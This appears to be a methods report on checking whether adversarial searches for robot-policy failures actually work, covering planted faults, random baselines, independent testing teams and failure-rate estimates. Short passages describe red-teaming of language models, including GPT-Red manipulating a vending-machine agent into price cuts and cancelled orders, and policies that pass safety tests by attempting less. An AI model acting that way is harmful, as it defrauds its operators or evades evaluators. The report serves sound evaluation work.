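Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases the model's error fastest. A model with gradient masking has no useful gradient to follow, but small changes can still fool it. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes: a step such as rounding that has no gradient, randomness that changes the gradient each time, and long chains of calculation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. Carlini and colleagues warn that training on weak attacks can also mask the gradient by leaving it pointing in an unhelpful direction.

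For robot searches, which compare scores instead of following gradients, the equivalent is a score that retraining has made nearly the same for every scenario. Suppose the retrained plug policy fails in one rollout in 1,000 wherever the search begins. A batch of ten scenarios with ten rollouts each then has about a 90% chance of containing no failures, in which case all ten scenarios tie.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how hard such failures are to find in simulated humanoids trained to stand without falling. The median humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a random test would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training had used, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The team also replayed every starting position that had led to a fall during training. One of the five humanoids fell from none of these positions but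 still fell from others.

To solve this, the team trained a program to recognize dangerous starting conditions, using versions of the same agent from earlier in training, which fail more often. They then tested the conditions the program rated worst, and found a fall after a median of 33 episodes and a car crash after 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The plug company could do the same with versions of the policy saved partway through retraining. It should also run a search from scratch, because the method works only if the weaker versions fail in ways similar to the final one.

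Work on language models shows that a search's score can stay flat even when there are failures to find. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that two existing methods found no successful attacks on two versions of GPT-5.6, while an attacker that had practised on weaker models succeeded in 93.8% and 45.0% of test cases within ten attempts. Flat scores are also a known problem in software testing. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) finds that the scores guiding tests of whole systems are mostly flat, which makes searching harder. *SHIFT* (2026) shrinks the flat regions so that a simple search can cross them.

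### Run the same search on the original policy

The tester first runs the held-out search on the original policy, with the same settings, ranges and budget. The original policy is the simplest positive control, a policy known to be faulty, in which a working search must find failures. The plug company's first search flagged 7.5% of its scenarios, so a new search over similar ranges that finds nothing is almost certainly broken. For example, a setting may never reach the simulator, or the program may record failures as successes.

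Passing this check shows only that the search can find common failures. After retraining, the remaining ones are likely to be rarer.

Engineers often change more than the training data. Carlini and colleagues advise removing the parts of a defence that are meant to add robustness and attacking what is left. If the attack still fails, the other changes are probably blocking it. Suppose the plug engineers also added small random movements to help the arm feel for the socket. The tester can add these movements to the original policy and search again. If the search now finds far fewer failures, the tester should replay the known failures with the movements switched on. If the policy still fails, the movements have only made the scores too noisy to guide the search. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks fail most often because the model is randomised.

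### Plant a fault

A planted fault is a harder positive control, because the tester can make it as rare as the failures that might remain. Zimmermann and colleagues plant one for each test image:

1. They make slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted amount of change and some exactly at its limit.
2. They keep the whole model except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly.
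3. Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, because the new model classifies it differently from the original image.
4. They run the original attack, unchanged, on the new model. To pass, it has to succeed for at least 95% of images.

For one defence, the original attack succeeded only 4% of the time in the test. The team fixed an error in the evaluation code and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75. The corrected attack succeeded every time in the test and reduced the real defence's accuracy from the reported 60% to 1% or less.

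A tester can plant a fault without retraining the policy. A few lines of code around the policy can push the arm off target whenever the rim is wide and the socket is turned left. In other conditions the policy behaves as before, so the search gets almost the same scores as in the real test. The push should grow gradually as conditions approach the faulty region, because no algorithm can find an abrupt fault except by chance.

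The fault also has to be the right size. If it covers one ten-thousandth of the range, 860 random scenarios have about an 8% chance of hitting it, so a search that finds it in most runs is clearly better than random sampling. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. They then compare the attack with random guessing at that difficulty. If random guessing does about as well, the attack has failed, even if its score is perfect.

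Someone other than the search's designer should choose the faults. The faults should be of several kinds, because a search that finds a lighting fault may still miss one in plug shape. A more realistic alternative, which takes more resources, is to retrain another copy of the policy without one group of found failures and check that the search finds that group.

If the robot has a monitor that stops the arm when something looks wrong, the search must find failures that the monitor misses. For defences of this kind, Zimmermann and colleagues test whether the attack can avoid the detector and, separately, whether it can trigger the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

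Two flawed evaluations passed Zimmermann and colleagues' test, so passing it does not prove that an evaluation is sound. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to push the model away from its own answer rather than the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

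### Widen the ranges until the policy must fail

An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image. Athalye and colleagues treat a success rate below 100% in this case as a warning sign, along with a success rate that doesn't rise when the limit is raised. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the limit, up to the point where the rate reaches 100%.

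Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran this check on six published image classifiers with a reputation for robustness. They tried two versions of a standard automated attack on ten images per model. Even without limits, both versions failed on all ten images for one model and on two to five for the others. The search got stuck in regions where the score gave no direction, so the models' reported robustness may be too high.

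The tester can check the search by including scenarios that are impossible for the plug robot, such as a rim wider than the socket or a socket out of the arm's reach. The search should quickly find failures there, and the policy's worst success rate should fall as the ranges of these settings grow. If it doesn't, the search may be stuck near its starting points, or the settings may have no effect. Failures in these scenarios don't count against the policy.

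The tester has to choose a change that makes the task impossible for the policy. Total darkness won't stop a policy that works from joint angles and a target position. But if a policy that is supposed to use its cameras still inserts plugs in the dark, it has probably learned to ignore the cameras.

### Compare with random search

With the same number of rollouts, the main search should find more failures than random sampling. Carlini and colleagues suggest comparing the two case by case as well as on average. If random sampling finds a failure in a starting scenario where the main search found none, the tester should find out why. Athalye and colleagues describe a related warning sign, an attack that does worse with many steps than with one. The equivalent for a robot is a search whose last rounds are no more damaging than its first random batch.

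If both searches find nothing, the comparison gives no information. In Uesato and colleagues' humanoid test, a few thousand random episodes would usually have found no failures, and neither would a broken search. When this happens, the planted faults have to be used to check whether the main search works.

### Check whether a longer search would find more

The tester can double the budget until the yield levels off, but this works only when the search finds some failures. If it finds none, the yield is level at zero from the start, so the tester has to look at the scores instead.

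Pintor and colleagues record an attack's best score so far after each step. They divide the improvement over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run, and count the attack as unfinished if the result is 1% or more. Suppose the plug search looks for the smallest gap between rim and socket, and that gap falls from 2.0 millimetres to 0.4 over the whole search, and from 0.6 to 0.4 in the last ten rounds. The result is 0.2 ÷ 1.6, or 12.5%, so the search was still approaching a failure when it stopped. Before relying on this result, the tester should rerun the best scenarios to confirm the improvement.

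Stopping an attack early can change the result. One defence that Pintor and colleagues re-examined had kept 48% accuracy against a 10-step attack, but its accuracy fell to zero when the attack ran for 100 steps.

Pintor and colleagues also found that the four most widely used attack libraries could return the last attempt even when an earlier one had succeeded. In one evaluation, this hid successful attacks on 23% of images. A robot tester can avoid the problem by saving every rollout and counting failures across all of them, not just in the search's final output. Pintor and colleagues stress that passing all their checks rules out only known problems, and a stronger attack may still succeed.

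### Confirm that the scenarios remain solvable

A clean result can also come from the tester's filter. Testers need to discard impossible scenarios, but a filter that is too strict will discard genuine failures as well. The tester should keep every discarded scenario in which the policy failed and try some of them with another controller or a person operating the arm. If either succeeds in one of them, that scenario was possible and the result wasn't clean.

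The share of the budget that went on impossible scenarios is also worth checking. They get the worst scores, so a search moves towards them. If they took up most of the later rounds, the search has barely tested the possible ones.

In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, the adversary's reward for a scene is (1 − *a*) × (*b* − *a*), where *a* is the success rate before revision and *b* is the rate two cycles later. The reward is zero if the rate falls. Raising success from 20% to 90% gives a reward of 0.56, while an impossible scene gives none. Improvement proves that a scene is possible, but a scene without improvement may still be possible, because the policy may not have learned it yet.

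### Policies that pass by giving something up

A policy may stop reacting to a disturbance by ignoring the information it affects. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, but models trained to resist small changes may still label it a 3. One model was mathematically guaranteed to be 87% accurate under changes up to a set limit. The researchers altered digits by hand within that limit so that people would read them differently. The model's labels matched people's on only 12% of these images, about the rate expected from guessing. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it relied on the assumption that changes within the limit never alter the right answer.

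Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found a similar problem in robots. They trained two copies of SmolVLA, a small VLA, on simulated LIBERO tasks, one with the normal images and the other with data augmentation, which randomly changed the images' colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The colour changes covered every hue, so a red object could appear blue or green.

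The team then used Bayesian optimisation to find a damaging spotlight. The search varied the lamp's colour, intensity, height and beam width, and tried 300 settings for each group of tasks. It scored each setting by both how far the light pushed the arm off its usual path and whether the task failed. For comparison, the team picked a new spotlight at random for each episode. The spotlight results come from 500 episodes per condition.

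| Task group | Policy | No spotlight | Random spotlights | Optimised spotlight | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Unaugmented | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spatial | Augmented | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Object | Unaugmented | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Object | Augmented | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | Unaugmented | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
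| LIBERO-10 | Augmented | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

Augmentation looks like a complete success when judged by the spotlights alone. The search also passes the first check easily, because it reduced the unaugmented policy's success rate to zero on every group of tasks.

The result fails the comparison with random search. On the Spatial and Object tasks, the optimised light hurt the augmented policy slightly less than random lights did. The differences are small enough to be chance, but an optimised light should do clearly more damage than a random one if damaging lights exist. Watanabe and colleagues don't say whether they optimised the light again for the augmented policy. If they reused the lights found against the unaugmented one, they only replayed old failures. If they did search again, either the policy has no serious weakness to these lights or the search failed to find one.

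The augmented policy did about as well on grey images as on colour ones. This suggests a different problem, which is that the policy had stopped using colour. Ignoring colour did not lower its performance in simulation, because LIBERO tasks rarely require the robot to tell apart objects that differ only in colour.

The team therefore tested physical robots on two tasks. The arm had to put a red ball in a bin in the first, and choose between a red and a blue ball according to the instruction in the second. They also tested a third kind of training, ChromaGuard, which keeps the other random changes but doesn't change hue. Each figure is based on 40 trials for the single-ball task and 80 for the two-ball task.

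| VLA and training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Red or blue, normal light | Red or blue, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, unaugmented | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA, augmented | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π0.5, unaugmented | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| π0.5, augmented | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
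| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

Under normal light, the augmented SmolVLA succeeded in 39 of 80 choices and took the wrong ball in 37, which is close to choosing at random. The unaugmented policy took the wrong ball only twice. This failure occurs without a spotlight but only shows up in a task where colour matters, so no spotlight search on the single-ball task could have found it.

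ChromaGuard's 95.0% shows that a policy can resist the light and still use colour. In a harder test with red and pink objects, it succeeded in 82.5% of 40 trials, compared with 65.0% for the unaugmented policy and 50.0% for the augmented one. Under the spotlight, ChromaGuard scored 72.5%, and in every failure it grasped an object of the wrong colour.

The evidence from π0.5 is much weaker. Even without augmentation, most of its failures came from taking the wrong ball, so it had little colour ability to lose. Its fall from 47.5% to 40.0% could be chance. ChromaGuard didn't clearly improve its choices under normal light either. The loss of colour vision is well established for only one of the two VLAs.

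### Ability checks to run beside every search

Watanabe and colleagues' tests suggest a few checks to run on both the original and the retrained policy under normal conditions.

| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | Repeat the undisturbed tasks that the original policy could do | Success falls on any task, even if the average holds |
| Missing information | Remove colour, a camera or the instruction | Success stays the same on a task that needs it |
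| Changed answer | Keep the scene and change the instruction, or swap two objects | The robot does the same thing as before |
| Close distinctions | Use the most similar objects that the robot must tell apart | The robot chooses the wrong object more often |
| Speed and refusals | Record the time taken and how often the robot stops or does nothing | The robot fails less only because it attempts less |

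*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* builds a strict version of the first check into training. It keeps a revised policy only if success improves on the new scene and doesn't fall on any original or earlier scene. The last check matters most when the search counts only collisions or other accidents, because a robot that never moves will pass. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about models that may refuse to answer, and advise measuring how often they refuse ordinary inputs.

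The tester can use the retraining recipe to decide what to test. For everything the engineers varied, the tester can ask whether any real task depends on it. If the plug company trained on many rim shapes, its policy may have learned to ignore shape. To check, the tester could present the arm with two sockets, only one of which fits the plug, and see which it chooses.

Changed-answer checks are best scored in pairs, with a pair counting only when both answers are right. Suppose a robot ignores colour and always takes the nearer ball. If the tester asks for red and then for blue in the same layout, the robot will be right exactly once, so it scores 50% over single trials but 0% over pairs. A robot that picks at random would score 25% over pairs, and one that succeeds nine times in ten with either instruction would score about 81%.

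## Using independent testing teams

A search can pass all these checks and still miss a failure because nobody thought to look for it. A search algorithm varies only what people tell it to vary, and the people who built a policy tend to choose the conditions they worried about while building it. A separate team will make different guesses about what can go wrong, and has no reason to hope that the search finds nothing.

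### What a second team adds

People make many choices before an automated search begins. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues decided that the attacker could change only one thing the target reads, such as a search result, or a small set of files. They tested it on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and gave it three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three. If the agent also had a weakness in how it handles refunds, GPT-Red would not have been looking for it in this test.

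The plug company's engineers vary only plug shape, socket position, starting position and lighting. Technicians who install such robots might ask what happens when the cable pulls on the plug, a pin is bent or dust covers the camera. A second algorithm searching the same four settings can't test any of these conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to use outside testers.

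Testers with no stake in the result are useful because testing involves many small judgements, such as whether a scenario is fair, whether two failures have the same cause and when to stop. A developer with a deadline can unintentionally favour the policy in these judgements. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had all done well in their own developers' tests, which is some evidence of this bias. But the outside researchers were also experts in attacks, so their success doesn't show how much their independence helped.

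### People compared with automated search

The best comparisons come from attacks on language models, and their results are mixed. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended models for a share of $20,000, and together they beat every defence they faced. The researchers' automated attacks also beat most of those defences, so the result is evidence that a large crowd is thorough, but not that one person does better than one algorithm.

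Wallace and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They took scenarios from the 2025 public competition and replaced each human-written attack with one written by a model. GPT-5.5, an ordinary language model, did about as well as the people on average when it couldn't test its attacks first. It did much better when it could, and GPT-Red did best. Practice against the target therefore explains part of the gap between people and machines.

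These results are averages, so they don't show whether people succeeded in scenarios where GPT-Red failed. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find other kinds of attack, and their preliminary experiments give this some support. An attacker trained against a single model often ended up using a narrow class of attacks, and the team had to train it against many models to get more variety.

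Neither study involved robots, and people can try far fewer scenarios on a robot. At one minute per rollout, a person watching a physical arm sees about 480 rollouts in an eight-hour day, and would need about 27 such days to match the 12,800 in Goel and colleagues' plug search. It makes more sense for people to propose new kinds of change, try each a few times, and pass the promising ones to an algorithm.

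### What independence requires

Two AI companies recently had to work out terms for outside testers. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involved four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and see information that outsiders normally can't. These evaluators study language models, but a robot company also has to work out such terms with its testers.

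#### Who pays

The company being tested often pays for the test. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled funding system exists. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, so Accenture also has future business at stake. Anthropic's criteria for independence are that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it.

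According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab takes no payment for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

A robot company that has to pay its testers should agree to pay a fixed fee for a fixed search budget, whatever they find. A bonus for each failure would encourage testers to report near copies as separate failures, and a payment that depends on deployment would encourage them to find none. Even with a fixed fee, testers may hope for repeat work from the company, so it would be better for a customer or an insurer to pay them if one is willing.

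#### Who chooses the scenarios

The company and the testers should agree on the threat model, and the testers should choose every scenario within it. OpenAI's planned work with METR is similar. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI selects the training run, and METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches within the agreed access.

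Limits on access can restrict this choice indirectly. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks employees help testers find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

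The technicians who reset a robot arm after each failed attempt may know more about its weaknesses than the company's written records show. An informed team should be free to interview them. The company will sometimes have good reasons to refuse a request, and Transluce's terms include a useful rule for this. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

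In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven academic institutions compare robot policies in pairs without knowing which policy was which. The evaluators chose the tasks and surroundings. More than 600 comparisons of seven policies produced a ranking, which the researchers found more accurate than those from conventional, centralised tests. The evaluators weren't trying to make the policies fail, so a good rank is weaker evidence of safety than surviving an adversarial search. But a company could copy the blinding by giving an outside team the original and retrained policies under code names.

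#### Who holds the unseen failures

The testing team should keep its scenarios and rollouts where the developers can't see them. This is difficult if the policy runs on the developers' server, because every camera image in the test passes through that server. The company can avoid this by giving the team a fixed copy of the policy to run itself. If it won't release a copy, somebody outside the development group should run the server and control its logs. Either way, the team should record a digital fingerprint of the policy's files so that everyone can later confirm which version the team tested.

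Embedded evaluators give up some of this separation because they work on the host's premises, using its equipment. That may be acceptable for a team that studies training records, but it is riskier for one whose scenarios have to stay out of the next round of training.

#### What the developers learn, and when

The developers should learn nothing about the search until it ends. Even a question such as "does the arm have a minimum speed?" reveals where the testing team is looking, so questions should go through a coordinator who doesn't work on the policy. If the team finds a failure that could injure somebody, however, it should report the failure at once and accept that the scenario is no longer held out.

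Developers also want time to act on the findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Fixing a robot policy usually means retraining it, so the testing team should publish its result for the version it tested, even if a newer one exists. The team can use a few examples to explain each cause of failure to the developers and withhold the other scenarios.

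#### Who may publish

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company's terms (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

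The terms were broader for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list important evidence it couldn't discuss. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

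OpenAI's terms also bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive its complete findings. Under Apollo Research's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

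A robot company should agree on the permitted redactions before the search starts, when nobody knows which findings will be embarrassing. Somebody outside the company, such as a customer's safety officer, should be able to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. The exact scenarios can stay private, because developers could train on them once they are published. The number of failures and their causes should be public.

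### Using a fresh team and an informed team

Telling a testing team everything and telling it nothing both seem to have advantages. A team that knows the earlier failures and how the engineers retrained the policy can aim at likely gaps, but this information may also lead it to repeat the first search's approach. A team without this information explores more freely but uses some of its budget on problems that the engineers have already fixed.

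Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers should be told more, because tests of a finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development and because many risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model. A robot's safety can also depend partly on controls outside its policy, such as a monitor or an emergency stop.

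The company can get both benefits by using two teams. Both searches stay held out as long as the developers learn nothing about them until the searches end.

| | Fresh team | Informed team |
|---|---|---|
| Receives at the start | The policy, the task, the permitted ranges and the safety rules | The same, plus the earlier failures, the retraining recipe and access to staff |
| Main job | Find problems that nobody expected | Find gaps in the repairs and damage caused by retraining |
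| Must avoid | Anyone or any software with knowledge of the first search | Telling the developers or the fresh team what it is trying |

Suppose the plug company has 30,000 rollouts to spend. It could run the test like this:

1. The company fixes the policy and the threat model, and appoints a coordinator who didn't work on either the policy or the first search.
2. Each team searches separately with 12,000 rollouts and records every failure.
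3. The coordinator reruns the failures and groups them by cause, without knowing which team found which.
4. The teams exchange their results, and the fresh team reads the retraining records. They share the remaining 6,000 rollouts to follow up new ideas.
5. The developers receive the findings.

Exchanging results is useful because each team may recognise a pattern in the other's findings. For example, the fresh team might find that a pulled cable twists the plug, and the informed team might notice that the retraining data never included a twisted plug.

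A company that can afford only one team should have it explore first and read the records afterwards, because the team can't forget what it has read. The team should save its first results before opening the records, so that nobody can later confuse the two stages.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap calculation for two searches also works for two teams. Suppose team A finds 24 failure modes and team B finds 20, with 12 in common. Together they have found 32 (24 + 20 − 12). B found half of A's failure modes. If B is equally likely to find a failure mode whether or not A found it, B probably found about half of all the failure modes. Since B found 20, the total is about 40 (24 × 20 ÷ 12), which leaves about eight that neither team found.

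Even if its assumptions hold, the estimate is imprecise because the counts are so small. A common small-sample version of the formula gives 39 failures in total, with an approximate 95% range of 30 to 48. The teams already know of 32, so between zero and about 16 could remain.

The estimate also depends on how the coordinator groups the failures. If three of the 12 shared failure modes turn out to have different causes in each team's results, only nine are shared and the estimate rises to 53. If the coordinator merges failures too readily, the estimate falls. The coordinator should therefore write down the grouping rule beforehand and shouldn't know which team found which failure.

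A more serious problem is that some failure modes are harder to find than others. Suppose the policy really has 80 failure modes, of which 20 are easy to find and 60 are hard.

| | Actual number | Found by A | Found by B | Expected in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 14 | 11.2 |
| Hard | 60 | 8 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Total | 80 | 24 | 20 | 12 |

The totals match the first example, so the teams would again estimate 40 failure modes and conclude that about eight remain, when 48 actually do. Each team's search looks more complete than it is because the teams overlap mainly on the easy failure modes, even though neither copied the other or made a mistake. The positive covariance in the joint-miss formula has the same cause.

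*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) shows how strong this effect can be. Students at two US universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all of the programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as often as independence would predict. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

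Those students wrote programs rather than searching for failures, but testing teams can share blind spots for similar reasons. Two teams may have read the same papers and use the same simulator. The overlap between the failures they find gives no information about failures that both are bound to miss.

Using a fresh team and an informed team can instead make the estimate too high. If the informed team concentrates on gaps in the repairs while the fresh team looks elsewhere, they will find fewer of the same failures than two independent teams would. To limit this, both teams should spend part of their budget searching the whole permitted range. The calculation should use only failures the teams found before exchanging results.

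The company can test the estimate with a third team, preferably one with a different background. If 32 of 40 failure modes are known, about 80% of what the third team finds should already be on the list. If it finds 15 and only seven are on the list, the same calculation gives 32 × 15 ÷ 7, or about 69 failure modes in total, so the company should keep searching.

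## Counting rollouts and estimating failure rates

The tester has to count rollouts to estimate how often the robot will fail and whether retraining made it fail less, because even a complete list of failure modes doesn't show either. These rollouts have to be separate from the ones used to find failures. The search keeps the scenarios that happened to score worst, so counting its rollouts would overstate the failure rate.

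Some robot researchers already use separate episodes to choose between saved versions of a policy and to score the one they chose. *Geometry-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Close-Fitting Wearable Insertion* (2026), which trains a simulated robot to slide a bracelet over a hand, picks the version with the highest reward from each training run. It then scores that version on 50 newly sampled episodes, so a lucky result during selection can't raise the final score.

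### Chance failures in the plug example

The plug company flagged 150 of its 2,000 scenarios because the original policy succeeded in five or fewer of ten rollouts. Suppose the policy's true success rate is 80% in nearly all of the 2,000 scenarios. A scenario with that rate still has a 3.3% chance of five or fewer successes in ten. About 65 of the 150 flagged scenarios (3.3% of 2,000) could therefore be ordinary ones that had unlucky rollouts.

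These 65 would appear to improve without any retraining. Their recorded success rate averages 48% because the company selected them for low scores, but their next rollouts will succeed about 80% of the time. The table assumes that the other 85 scenarios are real weaknesses with a true success rate of 30% and that the retrained policy succeeds 90% of the time in all of them.

| Scenarios | Original policy, as recorded in the search | Original policy, rerun | Retrained policy |
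|---|---|---|---|
| 65 flagged by chance | 48% | 80% | 90% |
| 85 real weaknesses | 28% | 30% | 90% |
| All 150 | 37% | 52% | 90% |

If the company compares the retrained policy with the search records, it will report a gain of 53 percentage points. The real gain on these scenarios is 38 points, and the other 15 come from selecting unlucky results.

The remedy is to rerun the original policy beside the retrained one, on the same scenarios and with new seeds. At ten rollouts per scenario, this takes 1,500 rollouts for each policy. The seeds have to be new because a simulator that repeats every random choice will also repeat the failures that happened by chance. The company should also exclude the search's rollouts from the comparison, because including them would bring back part of the error.

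A formula can't replace the rerun, because the number of chance failures depends heavily on a success rate that the company doesn't know. If the true rate were 90% instead of 80%, only about three of the 2,000 scenarios would be flagged by chance. At 80%, running every scenario 20 times in the search and flagging those with ten or fewer successes would reduce the chance failures from 65 to about five. But that would take 20,000 extra rollouts, far more than rerunning the 150.

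When a search reports only its worst result, chance can make the policy look worse than it is, even with many rollouts. Goel and colleagues measure the damage to a policy by its lowest success rate among the shapes tried. If the policy's true success rate were 50% on each of 100 shapes, the lowest rate measured over 128 rollouts per shape would still be about 39% by chance. In their hardware trials, the original policy again did much worse with the two printed CrashShapes than with the ordinary plug, so both were real weaknesses.

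Even after rerunning, the comparison favors the retrained policy because the scenarios are the original policy's weak spots. A policy that was no better overall but had different weak spots would also look like an improvement. The company can check for this by running both policies on the failures that the held-out search finds in the retrained policy. If the original does much better on those, retraining has at least partly exchanged old failures for new ones.

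### How often found failures recur

Some failures in driving simulators disappear when the same scenario is rerun. The best evidence comes from *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used eight search tools to generate 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car collided in 658 of them. Each of nine reruns reproduced between 86% and 91% of these collisions, but only 471 (71.6%) recurred in all nine.

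Apollo's planning software gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but repeated simulations of the same scenario can end differently. The system's parts exchange messages in real time, and small differences in timing change what the planner receives. In one scenario, the car avoided the collision in 16 of 20 simulations. In the other four, it turned left from the wrong lane and cut off a waiting vehicle.

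Simulators differ greatly in how repeatable they are. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each in the CARLA simulator. The number of safety violations changed between runs in 31.3% of them, although the team had controlled the driving system's own randomness. In another simulator, MetaDrive, the number stayed the same between runs for every scenario they tested. When a simulator is that repeatable, an identical rerun gives no new information, so the tester has to vary something small, such as the robot's exact starting position.

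In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that 1% to 74% of tests switched between pass and fail, depending on the setup. Some of the failures were simulator faults. In one run, the car left the road for no apparent reason and crashed into a building, while another run of the same scenario was uneventful. Someone should therefore watch the recordings of failures that rarely recur.

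Amini and colleagues also compared running each test once with running it several times and keeping the worst result. They found between 12 and 888 more failures when they kept the worst result. This method helps find failures but overstates the failure rate, because a scenario that fails one time in ten has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

An intermittent failure can still be important. In the plug example, the 65 chance failures are real, but those scenarios are no worse than the rest. If the arm injures somebody in one rollout in 20, the company should keep that scenario even though most reruns will pass. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that gave inconsistent results. That makes sense for building a clean dataset, but in a safety test it could remove the intermittent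 failures that matter most.

Robot policies can add randomness of their own. The VLA GR00T N1.7, for example, turns random noise into actions, so it can act differently when given the same starting scene and instruction. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied its failures in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. Their method cuts a failing test down to the part that causes the failure. It tries each shortened version once, then repeats the promising ones 30 times to check that the same kind of failure still occurs. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. They help engineers find the cause, but they are new scenarios, so their failure rates don't apply to the originals.

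A robot team can use the same two stages, rerunning every flagged scenario ten times and then running those that fail again another 30 times. In the plug example, about two of the 65 chance failures would fail again in the first stage, compared with 81 of the 85 real weaknesses. A team can't use the driving figures to predict how many failures will recur for a robot arm, so it should measure and report its own recurrence rate.

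### Search yield and failure rate in use

Even after the tester has confirmed every failure, it is easy to confuse the search yield with the failure rate in use. The search yield is the share of searched scenarios in which the policy fails. The failure rate in use is how often the policy would fail in the conditions it will meet in use.

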